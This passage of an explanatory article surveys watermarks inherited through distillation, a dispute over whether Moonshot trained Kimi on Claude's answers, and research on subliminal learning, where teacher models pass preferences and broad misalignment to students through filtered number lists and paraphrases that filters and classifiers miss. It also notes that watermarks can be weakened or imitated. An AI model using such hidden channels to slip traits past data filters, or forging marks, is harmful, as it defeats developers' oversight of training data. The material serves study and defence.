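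This argument is weaker than it looks. Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 is dated 9 June, which leaves five weeks. Moonshot could also have added Fable's answers late in training, since fine-tuning takes much less time than building a model. The argument also doesn't apply to older Claude models. Still, Anthropic's own September report doesn't support the claim about Fable. It says the requests Moonshot relayed went mostly to Opus models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu.

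A watermark test could in principle help with such a dispute if the teacher model's text had been watermarked at the time. Anthropic had not yet announced a watermark.

### Models that call themselves Claude

When a model identifies itself as another company's model, users often take this as proof that it was trained on that model's output. RedUSERS's *Kimi ya no se presenta como Claude* (2026) describes a test by Benji Berczi and Kyuhee Kim of how seven models identify themselves. When not told to play a role, most of the models usually identified themselves correctly, but Kimi K3 called itself Claude in four of ten trials. It stopped doing so on 20 July, which suggests that Moonshot had changed something on its servers.

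Because the sample is small, four in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The answer also has several possible causes. Moonshot may have trained K3 on Claude's answers, or K3 may have learned the phrase from conversations with Claude posted online. If Moonshot was forwarding requests to Claude at the time, some of the answers may have been true. Berczi and Kim concluded that the results did not prove distillation of any particular model, though Kimi's results were consistent with the use of several models during its development.

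They also asked the models to adopt other identities. Google's Gemma claimed to be Claude every time it was asked, but never ChatGPT. Alibaba's Qwen claimed to be Claude in all ten trials, while Kimi did so in only five. Whether a model will use a rival's name is therefore a poor guide to which model's output it was trained on.

Self-identification is also easy to change, and Moonshot apparently corrected K3's within days of its release. A statistical trace, by contrast, is spread over many word choices, so nobody can see it by reading a few answers.

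### Weakened and imitated marks

Research has found that a determined party can weaken or imitate inherited marks. A negative result therefore cannot clear a developer who had a reason to hide the teacher. A positive result is still strong evidence that the pattern is present, but someone may have imitated the mark to frame an innocent developer. The p-value does not account for this possibility, because it is calculated on the assumption that the suspect model's text is unrelated to the key unless the model learned from the teacher's marked output.

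An accuser can strengthen the case with evidence that someone else would find hard to fake, such as dated account records or a student model's memorization of answers that only one customer received. Testing by an independent examiner would also help. The provider usually holds both the key and the account records, so the developer it accuses cannot check either.

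## Inherited signatures and the hidden transfer of traits

Watermarks show that a student model can learn a pattern that no reader would notice in its training text. A stronger claim is that generated text can pass on preferences or harmful behaviour in the same hidden way. The main evidence is *subliminal learning*, which Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported in a 2025 preprint. According to Hughes's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, *Nature* published the latest version in 2026.

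### Owls in number sequences

In the best-known experiment, Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love owls and then asked it to continue lists of numbers. In one example from a later version of the experiment, in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), the teacher was given 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711 and continued with 654, 823, 571, 298 and 436. Software discards any answer that contains something other than numbers in the requested format. The student starts as a copy of the same model, without the owl instruction, and trains on the remaining answers.

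Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) report in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that after this training, Cloud and colleagues' student models named the owl as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), the filter had removed 23–38% of the number data, and each student trained on 10,000 of the remaining examples.

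The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step solutions to maths problems. In another experiment, earlier training had made the teacher broadly *misaligned*, meaning that it gave harmful answers on many subjects. Students trained on its number sequences also became misaligned, even though the team had removed numbers with negative associations. Language models used as classifiers could not reliably detect the trait in the data.

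However, the number experiments worked only if the teacher and student shared a base model or had closely matched ones. Cloud and colleagues explained this with a proof about small training steps. Suppose a model has two weights, *a* and *b*. Its answers about numbers depend on *a* + *b*, and its answers about owls depend on *b* alone. Raising *b* by 1 in the teacher makes the teacher's answers favor owls and also raises *a* + *b* by 1.

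A student with the same starting weights then trains on the teacher's numbers until its *a* + *b* has risen by 1. Both weights affect the sum equally, so training raises each by 0.5. The student has moved halfway towards the teacher's preference for owls, though none of its training text mentions owls. In a different model, the answers about numbers might depend on *a* + *c*, and the same training would leave *b* unchanged.

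For real models, let Δ be the list of changes to the teacher's weights, and let *J* be a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs shift by about *J*Δ. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first small step is proportional to *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The dot product of this step with Δ is proportional to |*J*Δ|², which is never negative, so the step cannot point away from the teacher's changes, whatever the training text is about.

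This argument applies to a teacher whose weights have changed. A teacher that was only given an instruction still has its original weights, so its influence on the student needs another explanation.

### Paraphrases that keep the meaning

Number lists are unusual training text, so Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase statements about subjects such as microscopes and software. A second model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, and the team discarded any that scored 0.95 or less out of 1 or contained words related to the animal. The students were copies of GPT-4.1 nano trained on 10,000 paraphrases.

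Preference for the dolphin was 19.1 percentage points higher, and for the eagle 11.1 points higher, than among students of a teacher that had no such instruction. The increases for the elephant and wolf were under three points, and the result for the owl was not statistically significant.

The effect persisted when the sentences contradicted the teacher's preference. A teacher with a preference for dolphins paraphrased insults such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies", and its student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. The student's preference did not change significantly when a neutral teacher paraphrased the insults, so frequent mention of dolphins does not explain the result. Some paraphrases may still have hinted at the teacher's preference through their meaning, because the team relied on models and spot checks to judge them. In the dolphin set, the team found that 0.3%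 of accepted paraphrases had softened or reversed the insult.

### How numbers can carry a preference

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, some of them compatible. Zur, Loftus and colleagues proposed *token entanglement* in *It's Owl in the Numbers*. *Was it owl a dream* explains that a language model's internal state has fewer dimensions than its vocabulary has tokens, so the model cannot adjust every token's probability independently. An instruction that makes "owl" more probable also makes certain unrelated numbers more probable. A student model that learns to write those numbers more often may then become more likely to write "owl".

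Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found that the effect persisted without entangled tokens in the training data. They traced it to *divergence tokens*, the few positions where teachers with different biases would output different next tokens. For example, after the same numbers, a teacher biased toward owls might output 7 where one biased toward cats would output 4. Training only on these positions preserved the effect, while excluding them weakened it.

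*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how unevenly the signal is spread across tokens. It compared each token's probability under biased and neutral instructions. On average, the five tokens with the largest differences in a sequence accounted for 67% of the sequence's total difference when the bias was a preference for owls, and 71% when it was a tendency to give malicious answers.

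Divergence tokens show where the signal is in the text, but not why learning it changes the student's favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. A model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers called *activations*. The instruction to love cats shifts these activations in roughly the same direction on every prompt. Researchers call such a shift a *steering vector* because adding it to a model's activations can change what the model does.

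When the team removed this shift from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, the students acquired almost none of the preference. When the team used the shift instead of the instruction, the students acquired it. The students' activations had moved in a similar direction, and undoing that movement removed more than half the effect. The shift also helped predict which of 16 animal preferences would transfer. The four that could not be induced by adding the shift directly did not transfer through numbers either.

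Blank and colleagues also steered teachers with random vectors that had no recognisable meaning. The students learned these vectors too, but showed no corresponding trait in their behaviour. A student can thus inherit an internal change from its teacher without any visible effect on its preferences.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found a much simpler signal in small models. They recorded how often a biased teacher began its answers with each number, then built artificial sequences by drawing every number at random with those frequencies. The order of the numbers no longer depended on the teacher, but the sequences still produced 40–92% of the original transfer in three versions of Pythia-160M, though only 5–36% in four OLMo models with a billion parameters.

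In Pythia, the signal is therefore partly a bias in how often certain tokens appear, much like a green list with a window of *k* = 0. In larger models, the signal seems to depend more on the order of tokens. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled GPT-4.1 nano's numbers across its answers, which keeps their frequencies the same, transfer fell sharply. Schrodi and colleagues found the same in Qwen and Gemma.

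### Why some replications failed

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that a teacher's preference transferred most strongly at intermediate sizes of the LoRA add-on and did not transfer under full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues later showed that the peak at intermediate sizes came from using one learning rate for every size. When the rate was tuned for each size, the smallest add-ons transferred the preference best. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that loved cats, a student with a rank-1 add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

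Full fine-tuning also transfers the preference when there is enough data. With 500,000 different sequences, fully fine-tuned students and students with every tested add-on strongly acquired the preference. Repeating the same 10,000 sequences 40 times was much less effective for students with large add-ons. Feng and colleagues suggest that constraints on training and larger datasets both discourage the student from memorising examples. The student then has to fit all the examples through a simpler change, which may be adopting the teacher's preference.

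The effect can also be limited to the context in which the student trained. Nief and colleagues trained students on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, and used Qwen's standard system prompt during training, a short text that identifies the model as Qwen. Students answered "wolf" up to 50% of the time when tested with the same prompt, but never more than 13% of the time without it. Watermark detection can be similarly sensitive to the prompt. WM-Basin detected about half as many students when the tester did not use the developer's instruction.

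The effect varies even when the training conditions are suitable. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that preferences can also pass between models that process images, but the strength of the effect depended on the preferred animal, the model and how the teacher generated its numbers.

### Comparing traits with watermarks

Vo and colleagues call watermark radioactivity the nearest known case of a signal that survives training on generated text. They did not test a watermark, so the comparison relies on separate experiments.

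| | Inherited watermark | Subliminally learned trait |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the signal in the text | Requires the key | Readers cannot see it, but a model may help to recover it |
| Transfer between model families | Reliable | Usually weak |
| Effect beyond word choice | No clear effect on test scores | Preferences, harmful answers and at least one skill |
| Amount of text | As little as 1,000 marked answers among 100,000 | Often 10,000 answers, all from the biased teacher |
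| LoRA instead of full fine-tuning | Weakens the trace | Strengthens the effect |
| Thorough rewriting by another model | Removes most or all of the trace | Not clearly tested |

Searching for a subliminal trait does not require a secret key. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes SALVE, a method that reconstructs the teacher's hidden instruction from the data. It roughly recovered the instruction even from datasets that failed to change the student, including those for two Llama-3 students that showed very little transfer. A trait that readers cannot see can therefore still be detectable, but detecting it in the data does not mean the student will acquire it.

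The amounts of text are hard to compare because the tests measure very different things. A watermark test can detect a tiny excess of green tokens by counting hundreds of thousands of predictions. In most subliminal experiments, researchers ask the student about its favourite animal and look for a change of many percentage points. A test that crude would miss many watermarks, and researchers might find more weak transfer between unrelated models if they tested preferences as sensitively as watermarks.

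Tang and colleagues ran such a test by training thousands of students under different settings and counting those that gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any student in a control group. The last column gives the median increase over a matching control, in percentage points, among the students that passed this test.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase |
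|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

In the last row, 774 students were above every control, and chance alone would rarely put more than 229 there. So transfer does not strictly require a shared base model, although it is far stronger with one. The models were small, and the strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the students' command of language.

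Experiments with ordinary text have found stronger transfer between model families. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that preferences could pass from one family to another even after the text was filtered and paraphrased. But Feng and colleagues report that later investigations found faint traces of the preference in the text's meaning, and that people and language models could often identify them. The transfer may therefore depend on clues that the filters missed, which would make it a different phenomenon from the one in the number experiments.

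Traits can also change a much wider range of behavior than watermarks do. The teacher in *Beyond Owls* (2026) had learned to count letters in words, and a student copied from the same original model became better at counting letters after training on the teacher's answers to ordinary instructions. A control student trained on the original model's answers stayed at 26.6% accuracy. The nearest equivalent among the deliberate marks is *Radioactive Feedback*, where students inherited preferences for particular problem-solving methods. However, the judge rewarded those methods directly, so the students did not have to infer them from unrelated text.

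A trait can also pass through several models. Vo and colleagues started a chain of ten students from each of three teachers. Each student was a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained on numbers generated by the model before it. When asked to choose an animal, the teachers always mentioned owls, the first students did so in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth students in 21.1%. The unmodified model never did. The team had selected two of the three teachers because more of their data passed the filter, so a typical chain might lose the trait sooner.

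The comparison is least certain for rewriting. WM-Basin missed most students after another model moderately rewrote the text, and *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) also found that paraphrasing can remove an inherited watermark. But in Gisler and colleagues' experiment, the biased teacher wrote the paraphrases, so the rewriting introduced the signal. They did not have a neutral model rewrite the text again, which would have been the equivalent test. Draganov and colleagues used another model to paraphrase, but their text may have contained clues in its meaning, which a faithful paraphrase would preserve.

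### The argument that they are the same phenomenon

A distortion-free watermark is imperceptible in a single text, but student models still learn it. Filtering text by subject or tone cannot remove the watermark, because the pattern is unrelated to either. A pattern caused by a teacher model's preference might likewise pass through any content filter.

The statistics are the same in both cases. Suppose a model normally writes each three-digit number 0.1% of the time, and a love of owls raises the rate to 0.12% for 100 of them. A list of ten numbers will then contain 1.2 of the favoured numbers on average, instead of 1. This difference is too small for a reader or a filter to detect in any single list. But 10,000 lists would contain about 12,000 favoured numbers instead of 10,000, a difference of 21 standard deviations. Training adds up small differences across examples in much the same way,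 so the student can learn a pattern that a filter would miss by checking one list at a time.

Students also inherit the teacher's ordinary fingerprint, which nobody added deliberately, and this strengthens the argument. A biased instruction changes the teacher's probabilities, so it should leave some traces in the students too.

### The argument that they are different

A watermark is an arbitrary table of local word preferences, with no systematic connection to owls, honesty or any other trait. A student could learn the entire table and keep the same goals. In experiments, students trained on watermarked text scored about as well as other students, which is consistent with this. However, nobody has tested them thoroughly for changes in preferences.

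Watermarks and subliminal traits also appear to differ in how they transfer between architectures. Watermarks passed from one teacher to 24 kinds of student, while subliminal traits pass strongly only between copies of one model or close relatives. Blank and colleagues attribute this limit to different models representing the same concept in different directions. When they added OLMo's steering vector for a trait to OLMo, the model became worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had written under the same trait.

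LoRA weakened watermarks but strengthened subliminal learning, which is further evidence that the two differ. A watermark consists of thousands of unrelated preferences, which a small add-on like LoRA has little room to store, whereas a love of cats may need only one change in direction. However, this evidence is weaker than it looks, because Feng and colleagues showed that comparing LoRA sizes can be misleading when the learning rate is not tuned for each size, and the same problem could affect the watermark results.

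### Which steps the evidence supports

The two arguments are compatible if subliminal learning has two stages. First, the student copies a bias in the teacher's tokens. Then that bias changes its behaviour on other subjects, because the model uses some of the same internal components for both. Inheriting a watermark requires only the first stage, since the test measures the same kind of token preference that was in the training text. Any model that can learn from text can copy this preference. The second stage depends on how the student is built, which would explain why traits rarely transfer between model families.

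Tang and colleagues' experiments support this division. They paired Pythia models from many points in their original training as teachers and students. Some models transmitted a preference well but acquired one poorly, and others did the reverse. The product of one number for the teacher and one for the student, corrected for how close together the two were in training, explained 95–98% of the variation in transfer. Blank and colleagues' results with random vectors are also consistent with the division, because students learned the vectors without acquiring a trait.

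Research on watermarks supports the claim that text can carry a pattern that readers miss and student models learn, but not the further claim that such a pattern can change a student's preferences or values. The evidence for that comes from subliminal learning experiments, which several teams have replicated for simple preferences in students that share the teacher's base model. The evidence for the transfer of misalignment is narrower, and there is only weak evidence for strong transfer between unrelated models when the text's meaning gives no clues to the trait.

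The training text in these experiments also came almost entirely from one biased teacher. Developers normally mix text from several sources, and the number experiments do not show how small the biased share could be before the trait disappeared.

The risk is therefore greatest when a company trains a model on text from another version of the same model, as laboratories do when they generate training data with their own models. A company that distils a rival's model usually starts from a different base. Its model will probably inherit the rival's watermark and writing habits, but it is much less likely to inherit a preference that the meaning of the text does not reveal.

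### Filtering training data

Content filters are still useful because text that openly expresses a trait teaches it more directly. But generated text that passes a filter may still carry the influence of the model that wrote it. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote each piece of training text and testing that model for undesirable traits. Such records would also help with inherited watermarks.

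Developers can also examine a dataset as a whole, as SALVE does, instead of judging each example separately. A suspicious result would not show that a student will acquire the trait, because that also depends on the training method. Feng and colleagues recommend that auditors consider how the student will be trained. A dataset that seemed harmless under full fine-tuning could have a strong effect on a student trained with a small LoRA add-on.

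Tests of the finished student can also miss a trait if they omit the standard system prompt. When Vo and colleagues removed it, the tenth student in each chain never mentioned owls. On every test question, though, these students' activations were still shifted in the direction associated with the preference for owls, and they mentioned owls again when the prompt was restored.
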